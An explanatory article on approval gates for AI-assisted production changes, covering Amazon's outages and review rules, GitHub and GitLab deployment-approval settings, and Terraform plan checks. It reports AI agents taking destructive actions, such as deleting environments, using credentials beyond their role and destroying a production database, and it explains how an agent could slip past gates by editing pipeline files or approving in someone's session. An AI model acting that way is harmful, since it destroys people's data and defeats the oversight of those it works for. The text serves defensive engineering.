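A company can also give the agent its own role with fewer permissions. The agent then no longer inherits permissions by accident, and the logs show which actions were the agent's. This works only if the agent cannot obtain other credentials, as happened with the PocketOS agent. GitHub and GitLab can stop requesters from approving their own deployments, but that does not help if the agent submits a change from Ines's account and approves it from Tomas's.

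### What "peer review for production access" leaves open

After the outage, AWS introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" and, according to The Decoder, staff training. The Decoder thinks that adding these safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with Amazon's claim of simple user error, but the two are consistent because peer review is also a good remedy for user error. The new requirement does imply that at least some engineers could previously access production without a colleague's approval.

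Amazon has published little about the rule beyond its name. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Quinn describes it as peer review for AI-generated changes, but Amazon's wording does not mention AI, and a rule covering everyone's access would be much broader.

The most important ambiguity is probably the word "access", because approving someone's access is different from approving a change. Suppose Tomas approves two hours of production access for Ines at 10:00 so that she can repair a report, and her agent deletes the environment at 10:40. The platform permits the deletion because Ines's access was approved, although Tomas never saw the command. This kind of review meets the second condition for a gate, because Ines cannot issue the approval herself, but it fails the third because the approval does not cover an exact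 change.

Reviewing access is still useful because fewer people can change production at any moment, and each of them has given a colleague a reason. But it would have stopped Kiro only if the colleague had refused access, and a colleague has little reason to refuse an engineer who wants to fix a small problem. If Amazon instead means that a peer reviews every production change, the December deletion would have had to wait until somebody had read it.

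Amazon has also not explained whether the platform enforces the rule or managers do, whether an AI tool can serve as a reviewer, or what an engineer should do when production fails at night and no peer is awake. It is unclear which outages prompted the rule. In its statement to The Decoder, AWS wrote that it added the safeguards "following these events", but the plural may just be loose wording.

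### The retail outages of March 2026

On 2 March 2026, shoppers on Amazon's website saw incorrect delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide, and named Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in a much larger outage. US orders fell by 99 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages*. According to the internal documents, this second outage was caused by a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process.

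Press accounts disagree about which outage lasted six hours. The Indian Express says it was the one on 2 March. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, says it was the one on the Thursday, when shoppers could not reach checkout, account details or prices. The Indian Express lists the same symptoms for 2 March, so it may have merged the two outages. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, also describes an outage with these symptoms and reports that Amazon blamed it at the time on "a software code deployment".

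The 5 March outage is more instructive about approval gates because somebody could change a vital system without going through Amazon's approval process. It also lost Amazon about 50 times as many orders as the outage that the documents link to AI.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who runs the retail site's technology, examined the outages at the weekly operations meeting on 10 March. An internal document for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 and named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document, while a later article in Fortune (2026) credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. The public evidence does not show whether the deletion concealed an awkward finding or corrected a mistaken draft.

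Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems let this user error have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon did not date the incident, but 2 March seems likely, given Q's reported role that day.

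### The 90-day reset and Amazon's denial

Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset", according to Business Insider. It covered roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which can directly affect customers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives ordering and payments as examples. Before changing any of these systems, engineers had to have two other people review their work. They also had to use an internal documentation and approval tool, and an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. Amazon told the systems' owners, and the directors and vice presidents above them, to audit all production code changes in their organisations.

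Treadwell described these measures as temporary "controlled friction". He also promised more durable safeguards, some "deterministic" and some "agentic". A deterministic safeguard applies a fixed rule, so the same input always gets the same answer, while an agentic one relies on an AI model, whose answers can vary. An AI reviewer may well find faults that people miss, but the final check for a valid approval should be deterministic.

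Two-person review sets $k$, the number of approvals required in the gate formula, to two. That by itself would not have stopped the change of 5 March, which reportedly skipped the approval process altogether. To prevent this, Amazon would have to make the deployment system block any change that has no record in the approval tool. The new automated system may do this, but the press reports describe only what engineers have to do, not what happens if they don't.

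The Financial Times also reported a different measure, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it requires no such sign-off. In its public reply, Amazon went further, calling it false that the company "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools".

Read literally, this denial is compatible with the reset, because a rule requiring two reviewers for every change to a Tier-1 system would apply to all engineers, not just those who use AI. Amazon's reply does not mention the reset. Most likely, Amazon imposed one rule on all changes to its most important systems, and either dropped the AI-specific rule or never had one. The denial would mislead a reader who took it to mean that nothing had changed for engineers who use AI.

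If the 90 days ran from the meeting, they ended around 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether it then dropped the two-reviewer rule, extended it or replaced it with the durable safeguards it had promised, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reset worked. Even a fall in outages would be weak evidence that it did, because Amazon introduced the reset after four severe incidents in one week, and the following months would probably have been quieter anyway.

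### One gate for every change, or extra sign-off for AI

The two reported measures correspond to two general policies. A company can require the same approval for a change whether a person or an AI wrote it, or it can require extra sign-off when AI helped with it.

The case for extra sign-off is reasonable. Treadwell's note for the meeting acknowledged that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Engineers may also check AI output less carefully than they should. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's shared history). SonarSource sells a code-scanning tool and has an interest in such results, but if the figures are roughly right, the reviewer is sometimes the first person to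 read an AI-assisted change properly.

It is hard to know which changes are AI-assisted. The platform's log identifies an agent if it works under its own role, but a change with no agent in the log may still be AI-assisted. In the case Amazon described, the engineer read the tool's advice and then acted on it, so the change presumably looked like one made without AI.

Software cannot reliably tell from the text of a change whether a person or an agent wrote it. Ines could easily have typed the shop's original two-line script herself, character for character, and a detector could not have told her version from the agent's. Detectors may do better with long programs, which leave more room for a recognisable style, but a change that destroys production data can be one or two lines long.

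The company could ask requesters to declare their use of AI, but then the extra sign-off would depend on their answers. Even an honest engineer may not know whether an autocompleted line counts, and one in a hurry has an obvious reason not to declare it.

Amazon's engineers may also have had reasons to overstate their use of AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) publishes an internal memo acknowledging that Amazon has sometimes measured token usage (the amount of text that AI models process) and the adoption of AI tools. An engineer subject to both this measurement and the approval rule would want the same work to count as AI-assisted in the measurement but not under the rule.

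The memo also predicts that AI will be "at the center of software engineering practice". If that is right, nearly every change will soon be AI-assisted and fall under the special rule, but engineers will still disagree about which changes are exempt.

The table applies each policy to the three outages. The last two columns are inferences from the press reports and Amazon's replies.

| Outage | Reported part played by AI | Extra sign-off for AI-assisted changes | One enforced gate for every change |
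|---|---|---|---|
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Kiro made the change | Applies if the platform can tell Kiro from the engineer whose role it used | Holds the deletion until a colleague approves it |
| Retail site, 2 March 2026 | Q contributed, probably by giving an engineer bad advice | Applies if the engineer mentions the advice | Applies, but the reviewer may believe the same advice |
| Retail site, 5 March 2026 | None reported | Does not apply | Holds the change until somebody approves it |

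The AI-specific policy does not cover the largest of the three outages, and in the other two it depends on someone identifying or disclosing the use of AI. A narrower policy requiring extra approval for any request from an agent's own role would be easier to enforce, because the platform can check the role without asking anyone. Engineers could still avoid this rule by running the agent under their own role, as AWS's engineers reportedly did, so the engineers' roles would need an approval gate too.

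The main drawback of a uniform gate is the time it takes reviewers. Suppose a team of ten makes 40 production changes a day, and two reviewers spend 15 minutes each on every change. Review then takes 20 of the team's 80 working hours. If AI tools double the number of changes, review takes half the team's day, and people will start approving without reading. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that the volume of AI-generated code may overwhelm human testers, who will then turn to AI for help. Quinn complains that Amazon's remedy relies on the people it has been laying off. Roytburg counts about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, though Amazon denies that the cuts led to more outages.

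A company can reduce this burden by basing approval requirements on what a change could damage. Amazon's reset reportedly did this with its list of 335 systems. Such a list is weak because it depends on someone judging in advance which systems matter. Cost Explorer might never have been listed, since it is a reporting tool and, by Amazon's account, its 13-hour failure drew no customer inquiries. A rule based on the operation, such as requiring approval to delete any production environment, would have covered it.

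It still makes sense to tell the approver when AI has helped with a change, so they can check for typical AI faults, such as reliance on an old document. The labeling can be incomplete, because a change without a label still needs approval.

Neither policy ensures that reviewers know more than the requester. If two reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a fault and work independently, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If both check the change against the same outdated wiki, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the figure could be as high as 30 per cent. Requiring a senior engineer may not help much either, because research on review boards gives little support for sign-off from higher up as a way to prevent failures. In the wiki case, one reviewer who had recently worked on the system would probably have been more useful than two who had only read about it.

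## GitHub and GitLab: deployment approvals and who counts as the requester

Amazon has published little about how it enforces its approval rules, but GitHub and GitLab document theirs in detail. Companies use both services to store source code and to run the jobs that test and deploy it. Both can hold a deployment until somebody approves it, but their defaults differ, and both can fail to detect that the person approving a change told an agent to make it.

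### How a job waits

A company keeps its code in a repository, which records every version as a series of commits, or saved edits. A developer who wants to add commits to the main version opens a pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request, and colleagues can read the edits there before somebody merges them. The merge usually starts a pipeline, a series of jobs that test the new version and deploy it. A file in the repository defines those jobs. In GitLab, a deployment job can be as short as this:

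```
deploy:
  script: ./update-database.sh
  environment: production
```

The last line names the environment that the job deploys to. A protected environment has rules about who may deploy to it and who must approve. When the pipeline reaches this job, GitLab checks the rules for production and enforces them by holding the job. It doesn't send the script to a runner, the machine that executes jobs, until the required approvals have been given.

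According to GitLab's *Deployment approvals*, a company can set several approval rules for one environment, such as one approval from the security team and two from operations. Each user counts only once per deployment, even if they belong to both teams. After the last approval, somebody with permission to deploy still has to start the job by hand.

GitHub's approval process is simpler than GitLab's. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a company can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, and only one needs to approve. The reviewer opens the waiting run and presses "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". The job starts automatically once it has been approved and any other conditions, such as a timer, have been met. If nobody approves the job within 30 days, it fails.

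Both platforms restrict this protection by plan. GitLab offers protected environments only on its two paid tiers. On GitHub's Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only in public repositories, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. A small company with private code may therefore have a deployment pipeline that lacks an approval gate.

### Why credentials should arrive with the approval

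The job above waits only because its last line names production. If somebody deletes that line, GitLab can't connect the job to the protected environment. GitLab's *Protected environments* describes a related fault, in which a job without that line falls back to the project's ordinary permissions. An agent can delete the line as easily as any other, and might do so without intending to evade a rule, because the waiting job keeps it from finishing its task.

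If the script can still find the production password, it runs without approval. A company can prevent this by storing the password only as a secret in a GitHub environment. GitHub releases the secret only to jobs that name that environment and, if the environment requires approval, only after a reviewer has approved the job. The agent's edited job then starts immediately but fails because it has no password, while the unedited job can get the password once it is approved.

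This arrangement protects only the copy of the password the platform holds. The PocketOS agent found a working token in an unrelated file, and an agent could find an environment secret the same way if somebody had left a second copy in the repository. GitHub also warns about self-hosted runners, machines a company supplies itself. Jobs on them don't run in an isolated container, so an unapproved job might find what an approved one left behind.

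GitLab's equivalent takes more care to set up. GitLab's *Deployment safety* describes two settings for a secret. Marking it as protected restricts it to pipelines on protected branches or tags, but every job in such a pipeline can then receive it, including tests that run before anyone has approved the deployment. Also limiting the secret to the production environment should prevent this, because only jobs that name production will receive it, and those jobs wait for approval.

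In 2026, both platforms changed how jobs receive secrets. GitLab says its Secrets Manager, now in open beta, passes a secret only to jobs that explicitly request it. On GitHub, a job can now use an environment's secrets without recording a deployment. According to Main Branch, a newsletter that covers GitHub's releases, such a job fails immediately if the environment has a custom protection rule. This is the right default because the rule would have no deployment to check.

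### The defaults compared

| | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Can whoever started the deployment approve it? | Yes, unless the company turns on a setting that prevents it | No, unless the company turns on a setting that allows it |
| How many approvals? | One, from up to six listed people or teams | As many as the company's rules require |
| Does an approval expire? | The job starts after approval, so there is little to expire | No expiry documented; the approved job waits for someone to start it |
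| Can an administrator override the gate? | Yes, unless the company turns this off for the environment | Yes, an administrator can approve any deployment |
| What if somebody pushes a new commit after approval? | The new commit needs a new run, which waits for its own approval | The same |

GitLab and GitHub both now have a setting for self-approval, but they started from opposite positions. GitLab's *First-class concept for Deployment Approval (API Based)* records that GitLab planned from the start to prevent the person who triggered a job from also approving it. In GitLab's *Allow Owners/Maintainers to approve Deployments that were created by themselves*, a user objected that a team leader might need to fix production after hours and that GitLab should not make this decision for its customers. GitLab now has a checkbox that permits self-approval. GitHub originally let listed reviewers approve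 deployments they had triggered, and GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option to prevent this in October 2023.

GitLab's default of blocking self-approval is better because a team that needs self-approval will find out the first time a deployment is stuck, and can then decide whether to allow it. When self-approval is allowed by default, a team may not notice until it investigates an outage.

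The row on expiry matters more on GitLab. Suppose a colleague approves a deployment on Tuesday and the developer starts it on Friday. The commit is the same, but the production data may have changed. GitLab can make an older deployment job fail once a newer one has started, but this only helps if the team has deployed something in the meantime.

An administrator can bypass the approval gate on either platform. GitHub (2023) introduced its override as a "break glass" measure for emergency access. GitHub says the administrator uses it by choosing the environments, entering a comment and pressing a button labelled "I understand the consequences, start deploying". An agent working in the administrator's session could press this confirmation button. A company can turn the override off for production, which seems wise if it has another way to deploy in an emergency.

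GitLab administrators can approve or reject any deployment, apparently including those they triggered themselves, and GitLab documents no setting to remove this power. The log would show a self-approval as an approval rather than a bypass, so an auditor would have to know who the administrators were to notice it. For a company that runs its own copy of GitLab, the practical defence is to have few administrators and keep agents out of their accounts.

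### Approval to merge and approval to deploy

A pull request can have an approval rule separate from the one on the production environment. Many teams use only one, but each catches mistakes that the other misses.

Suppose Alice works on a company's billing service. She asks an agent to remove `old_plan`, a column of the customer database that she believes nothing uses. The agent finds no code in the repository that reads the column, so it writes a script to delete the column and its data. A reviewer of the pull request can check that the script deletes the right column and that the billing code no longer needs it. Whether the script should run on production this afternoon depends on other things, such as whether a recent backup exists and whether the new billing code is already live.

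If the team requires approval only to merge, the script may run minutes after the merge without anyone having considered the timing. A requester may also be able to avoid the merge by running a deployment job from an unmerged branch. Both platforms can restrict which branches deploy to production, but GitHub's "Protected branches only" option lets every branch deploy if the repository has no branch protection rules. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that the default should be no access, no branch would be able to deploy in that case.

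If the team requires approval only to deploy, one person has to judge everything at the end, which may be thirty commits by six developers. When GitLab began to show release notes on its deployment page, it asked users whether they had ever wondered what was in a deployment they had to approve. Rejecting the deployment also leaves Alice's script in the main version, so the next deployment will contain it too unless somebody takes it out. By then, the pipeline's earlier jobs have run code that no second person has read, using whatever secrets those jobs receive.

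GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) treats code review and deployment approval as separate decisions and recommends enforcing each one separately. A team probably needs both for a change that deletes data, but code review is usually enough for a change to a button's colour.

Deployment approvals and merge approvals also differ in what they cover. A deployment approval belongs to a pipeline run for one commit, so it covers an exact version of the code. A merge request, however, can change during review. By default, GitLab removes its approvals when somebody adds changes, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*. GitLab detects changes by comparing a fingerprint of the edits, called a patch ID, rather than a fingerprint of the whole repository. An approval can therefore remain in place after a rebase, which reapplies the same edits on top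 of a newer main version.

This saves reviewers from approving the same lines twice, but those lines can have a different effect in the newer version. If a colleague has since merged a report that reads `old_plan`, the reviewer's approval may still stand because Alice's edits haven't changed, even though the reason for it no longer holds. The deployment approval is then the last chance to notice the conflict with the new report.

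### Alice approves her agent's work

Suppose the agent commits its script and opens the pull request under its own account, `billing-bot`. The repository requires one approval from someone other than the author. Alice reads the script, finds it correct and approves it. The platform accepts her approval because `alice` and `billing-bot` are different accounts.

The log now shows an author and a reviewer, but only Alice has judged the change. She believed the `old_plan` column was unused, said so in her instructions to the agent, and still believed it when she reviewed the result. But her colleague Bob's monthly invoice program, which is in a separate repository, reads that column. Bob would very likely have known this, though the agent could not have found it by searching Alice's repository.

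In the gate formula, the set of requesters $R_c$ should contain Alice and the agent. The platform has put only `billing-bot` in it, so Alice is still an eligible approver.

If the agent had used Alice's own account, the same rule would have blocked her approval, because the author and the approver would both have been `alice`. Giving an agent its own account is otherwise good practice, but it lets Alice approve her own request if the rule only compares accounts.

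The table applies two rules to the variations. The first compares the approver's account with the author's. The second also treats whoever instructed the agent as a requester.

| Agent commits as | Who approves | Author may not approve | Author and instructing person may not approve | People who judged the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `billing-bot` | Alice | Accepts | Blocks | One |
| Alice | Alice | Blocks | Blocks | One |
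| `billing-bot` | Bob | Accepts | Accepts | Two |
| Alice | Bob | Accepts | Accepts | Two |
| `billing-bot` | The agent, in Bob's logged-in session | Accepts | Accepts | At most one |

Bob's approval is a useful check only if he reads the script, and neither rule can ensure that he does. In the last row, both rules fail because the platform treats the approval as Bob's. GitLab can optionally require approvers to enter their password or sign in again for each merge approval. An agent in Bob's browser could not meet that requirement without his password.

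### Whom each platform counts as the author

GitHub applies the second rule to Copilot, its AI assistant, which can write the code for a task and open a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if Alice gave Copilot the task, her approval does not count towards the number the repository requires, so another reviewer has to approve. She can still submit an approval, although during the preview in July 2025 GitHub did not let the person who assigned the task approve at all. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes the purpose as an independent review before the merge.

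The rule depends on GitHub having a record of who gave Copilot the task. If Alice's company runs a different agent under an ordinary bot account, GitHub may have nothing linking the account to Alice, so her approval would presumably count. The rule also has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals.

GitLab solves the problem with a feature called composite identity. When Alice starts an agent on GitLab's own agent platform, the agent receives a token that belongs to a service account (an account for software) but also carries Alice's user ID. GitLab allows an action only if both the service account and Alice have permission for it. The merge request names Alice as its author, even though the service account opened it, and by default GitLab doesn't let authors approve their own merge requests. GitLab's reason, given in its user documentation page *Composite identity*, is that "prompting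 an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing the code yourself".

That seems the right principle for approvals. Alice may not have typed a line of the script, but she decided to drop the column, and that decision needs a second opinion. She also remains accountable for it in the log. In recent versions of GitLab, the audit record of an agent's action lists the service account as acting "on behalf of" the person.

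The principle has gaps in practice, and GitLab's guide for its own developers, *Composite Identity*, shows some of them. A scheduled automation runs with no human user, so the service account is the author of whatever it produces. If Alice set up a weekly job that removes unused columns, she can apparently approve its merge requests, although each carries out her instruction.

Another gap is that GitLab, by default, lets people approve a merge request to which they have added commits, as long as somebody else opened it. Alice could have her agent add the deletion to Bob's merge request and then approve it herself. GitLab has an optional setting to prevent this, and it works for agents because GitLab records Alice as the committer of what her agent pushes. Even with the setting on, a rebase by a third person rewrites the list of committers and may make Alice eligible to approve again.

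Deployment approvals define the requester differently. GitLab bars the person who triggered the pipeline from approving the deployment, and when a merge starts the pipeline, that person is whoever merged. GitLab's *Add approval settings "Prevent approval by MR merge triggerer" for Protect Environment* came from a team whose leaders merged changes and then could not approve the deployments. Oddly, if Bob reviews and merges a script from Alice's agent, GitLab bars him from approving the deployment but allows Alice to approve it.

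The problem may be worse if the agent does the merging. According to GitLab's developer guide, GitLab's code should record the service account as the user behind a pipeline when the agent made the request. If GitLab's deployment check uses that record, the triggerer is the service account, so Alice can approve the deployment. GitHub's option to prevent self-review similarly bars the user who initiated the deployment from approving it, and that user may not be the person who instructed the agent. A team that relies on either check should test it with a pipeline that an agent started.

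Deployment approval is more robust when the approvers don't normally request changes to that service. GitLab supports this with deployment-only access, which lets members of an operations group deploy to production but not push or merge code. Alice then can't approve the deployment of her own change, whichever account merged it. A four-person company may not be able to spare anyone for this role, and would do better to require Bob's approval before the merge.

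### Copilot as author and reviewer

GitHub changed Copilot's part in approvals three times in 2026. The first change concerned workflows, GitHub's name for pipelines. When Copilot pushes a change, GitHub by default waits for a person to press "Approve and run workflows" before running the repository's workflows on it, because a workflow may have access to secrets. The wait also delays the tests that show whether Copilot's code works. Since March, administrators have been able to turn it off (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). A team that does so should first move its production passwords into a protected environment, since the code will run before anyone has looked at it.

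In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic code review to pull requests from bots, including Copilot's own agent. On 1 September, it announced that Copilot's approval can count towards the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in preview and off by default. GitHub withdraws Copilot's approval when somebody pushes new commits, and administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths.

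Together, the last two changes could defeat the rule that Alice's own approval doesn't count. Suppose her repository requires one approval and its administrator has turned on approvals by Copilot. Alice asks Copilot to delete the column, then Copilot reviews the pull request, finds nothing wrong and approves it. GitHub's announcement mentions no exception for pull requests that Copilot wrote, so its approval may well satisfy the requirement. Alice would still be the only person who had judged the change. Copilot would also have much the same information when reviewing the change as when writing it, and no particular reason to consider Bob's invoices.

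An AI review is still useful as an extra check, and it may be enough for a spelling correction in the documentation. For destructive operations, a team can exclude the relevant files from Copilot's approval. It can also require named teams to approve changes to chosen files, using a rule that became generally available in February. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) includes the example of a repository where every change to an `.sql` file needs a review from the data platform team. Under that rule, Alice's script would need the team's review, and Copilot is presumably not a member.

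GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes that Duo, GitLab's AI assistant, approve a merge request once the developer has fixed the critical problems Duo found. The approval would count if the developer's company has made Duo a valid approver.

GitLab's main addition in 2026 works at an earlier stage. Version 19.1 introduced beta rules that, for each of an agent's tools, allow its use, deny it, or make the agent ask first. GitLab describes the "ask" setting as requiring human approval, but the prompt goes to the agent's own user, so it is a confirmation, like Kiro's.

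### Settings the requester must not control

All of these rules are settings that somebody can change. The fourth condition for a gate is that the requester can't change its rules, and a team has to do some work to meet that condition on both platforms.

The pipeline file is the easiest to overlook, because it sits in the repository beside the code. An agent could delete the line that names production, or it could add to the job that contains that line. For example, it could add a command that copies the production password into a log, either in the job itself or in `update-database.sh`. The job would still wait for approval, but an approver who looks only at the pull request's title may approve it and give the new command access to the password.

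GitHub tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the directory that holds workflow files, but a rule is more dependable than alertness. An example from GitHub (2025) uses the required reviewer rule to require two approvals from one team for any change to workflow files. GitLab suggests keeping `.gitlab-ci.yml` in a separate project with its own permissions, so that developers can read it but only a few people can edit it. The scripts that the deployment job calls need the same protection.

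By default, GitLab prevents people from approving their own merge requests, but it also lets users change the approval rules on an individual merge request, which the creator can use to override that restriction. The default therefore stops Alice from approving her own merge request only if the team has also turned on "Prevent editing approval rules in merge requests". Even then, Maintainers, the role above Developer, can change the project's own list of approvers unless an administrator locks it for the whole installation.

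Staff changes can also affect who may approve a deployment. If the only approver for an environment leaves the project, GitLab keeps that person in the rule, and they can still approve if they have access another way, such as when the project is public. If somebody permanently deletes the approver's account, GitLab changes the rule so that any Maintainer can approve. This prevents deployments from being blocked forever, but it may make the requester an approver. GitLab records the change as an audit event, which helps only if somebody reads it.

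Exceptions to approval rules need the same protection as approvers. GitLab can exempt chosen service accounts and access tokens from its merge approval policies, so that routine automation such as version updates doesn't wait for a person. According to GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*, an exempt account can push directly to protected branches. An agent that runs under such an account, or finds one of its tokens, can change those branches without merge approval.

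The last way around the gate is to change the environment's own settings. A GitLab Maintainer can change the list of approvers for production or remove the protection at any time, without a second person. Senior developers are often Maintainers of the projects they work on, so the people who request the most important changes may also be able to remove the gate. To prevent this, GitLab allows production to be protected at the level of the group, a folder that contains many projects. Operators own the group, and developers may be Maintainers of projects inside it. A project can add restrictions to the group's rules but can't loosen them.

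Composite identity also limits an agent to the Developer role, even when the person who started it is a Maintainer, so the agent can't unprotect production. GitLab's Agentic Chat works without composite identity, so it presumably acts with the user's own access. If Alice is a Maintainer and asks the chat to find out why her deployment is stuck, it might be able to change the environment's protection.

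## Terraform: approving a plan that deletes infrastructure

GitHub and GitLab attach a deployment approval to one version of the code. That isn't precise enough for Terraform, a widely used tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform's effect also depends on its state file, a separate record of what already exists. The same code and command can therefore delete a few leftover servers or a company's entire production system.

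### How Terraform produces a plan

A team describes the infrastructure it wants in configuration files. Each server, database or network is a resource with its own block, such as this shortened one for the online shop's order database:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
  allocated_storage = 100
  storage_encrypted = false
}
```

When Terraform creates the database, it adds an entry to the state file that links this block to the real database in AWS. The next time somebody requests a plan, Terraform refreshes its copy of the state from the cloud platform, as HashiCorp, the company that makes the tool, explains. It then compares the state with the configuration. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the main outcomes:

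- If a resource is in the configuration but not in the state, Terraform creates it.
- If a resource is in the state but not in the configuration, Terraform deletes it.
- If a resource's settings have changed, Terraform updates it in place.
- If the platform can't make that change to an existing resource, Terraform replaces the resource. By default, it deletes the old one and then creates the new one.

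The plan lists these actions, and `terraform apply` carries them out. According to HashiCorp, `terraform destroy` creates a plan to delete everything Terraform manages in that workspace.

A plan is reliable only if the state file it is based on is accurate. With an empty state file, for example, Terraform plans to create a second copy of everything.

### The swapped state file at DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community whose free courses have had more than 100,000 sign-ups. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another project's website to AWS. The agent ended up deleting the production system of his course platform. Grigorev described the incident in his newsletter, alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

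Claude Code had advised him to give the new website its own Terraform project. He added it to the existing one instead so both could share a private network, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops. He thought his state file was in S3, AWS's storage service, but it was still on the old computer.

Terraform therefore started from an empty state and planned to create about 100 resources, when Grigorev expected five or six. The agent's permission prompts were turned off, and it began applying the plan while he was still puzzling over the number. He stopped the agent, then told it to delete only the duplicates, leave production alone and show him the list first.

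While the agent was deleting duplicate resources, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the new resources with the originals. The folder contained production's state file, which replaced the nearly empty one when the agent unpacked the folder into its working folder. The agent then proposed switching to `terraform destroy`, which would be simpler than deleting resources one by one. Grigorev agreed because he believed the state file still listed only the duplicates.

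Fortune traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. The missing state file started the trouble, but by itself it only led to duplicate resources. `terraform destroy` put production at risk only once the real state file was back.

The command deleted the network, the servers, the load balancers and the database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. The command also deleted the nightly snapshots, and Grigorev hadn't known that deleting the database could remove them. AWS's support staff restored the database 24 hours after the deletion, from a snapshot that Grigorev could neither see in his account nor restore himself. PocketOS's recovery also depended on such a copy. Grigorev had to buy a higher level of support, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill.

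The agent can still help prepare a Terraform plan, but he now reads the plan and runs the commands himself. According to the timeline in his newsletter, the command that deleted the infrastructure used Terraform's auto-approve option, which skips the usual confirmation prompt. A plan for that command would have listed the production database, so he would have had a good chance to stop if he had read it.

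He also moved the state file to S3, so a new laptop will start with the right state. That prevents duplicate resources but doesn't make `terraform destroy` safer, because with the right state the command deletes production. His new backups probably matter more. A nightly job exports the data to S3, outside Terraform's control, and another restores the latest automated backup as a new database and queries it to check that it works.

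Grigorev works alone, so no one else can approve his changes. He told Rootly that Atlantis, a tool that can limit production changes to a deployment pipeline, would be overkill for one person, who would be approving his own runs. That seems right, since he is only confirming his own changes when he reviews a plan. For someone working alone, independent backups are probably a better use of effort than an approval page.

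### A plan with 14 deletions

A larger team can do more. Suppose Ines, the developer at the online shop, asks an agent to retire the old recommendation service and encrypt the order database. The agent removes the old service's blocks from the configuration and stops the shop's load balancer from sending traffic to it. It changes `false` to `true` in the database's block and adds an alarm for low disk space. Terraform summarises the plan in one line:

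```
Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 14 to destroy.
```

One of the fourteen deletions may come from replacing the order database, even though the total looks reasonable for a service with a dozen or so parts. If the platform can encrypt a database only when it creates one, Terraform has to replace the order database to encrypt it, and it counts a replacement as both an addition and a deletion.

| Resources | Actions | Added | Changed | Deleted |
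|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order database | Delete, then create | 1 | | 1 |
| Disk-space alarm | Create | 1 | | |
| Load balancer's listener, which routes traffic | Update | | 1 | |
| Old recommendation service: six servers, six alarms and a target group | Delete | | | 13 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 | 14 |

The new database will be encrypted but empty, because Terraform manages the database as a resource and doesn't copy the orders from the old one.

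A setting called `create_before_destroy` makes Terraform create the new database before deleting the old one, instead of after. This can shorten an outage, but the orders are still lost unless somebody copies them across before the deletion.

### A rule that holds the database

A reviewer who had to approve every plan would catch this one if they read it carefully, but they would also have to read many harmless plans. A rule can sort the changes before anyone reviews them.

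The command `terraform show -json` converts a saved plan into JSON that a program can read. HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* says that a replacement appears as `["delete", "create"]` or `["create", "delete"]`, so a program can find every deletion by checking whether each resource's list of actions contains "delete". A program that looked only for `["delete"]` would find 13 deletions in Ines's plan and miss the database.

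This rule, written in Python, goes through the plan and collects the changes that need approval:

```
SAFE_ACTIONS = {"no-op", "read", "create"}
ROUTINE_TYPES = {
    "aws_instance",
    "aws_cloudwatch_metric_alarm",
    "aws_lb_target_group",
    "aws_lb_listener",
}

held = [
    r["address"]
    for r in plan["resource_changes"]
    if not set(r["change"]["actions"]) <= SAFE_ACTIONS
    and r["type"] not in ROUTINE_TYPES
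]
```

The rule holds any change that does more than create or read a resource, unless the shop has listed that resource type as routine. For Ines's plan, `held` contains only `aws_db_instance.orders`. The deployment system then waits for approval from Priya, who looks after the databases, or from Tomas if Priya requested the change. If `held` is empty, the plan runs immediately.

Terraform applies a saved plan as a whole, so the 13 routine deletions are held up along with the database change. Priya would presumably reject the plan and suggest copying the orders into an encrypted database first. If Ines takes the encryption out, the next plan has one addition, one change and 13 deletions, and it runs without approval.

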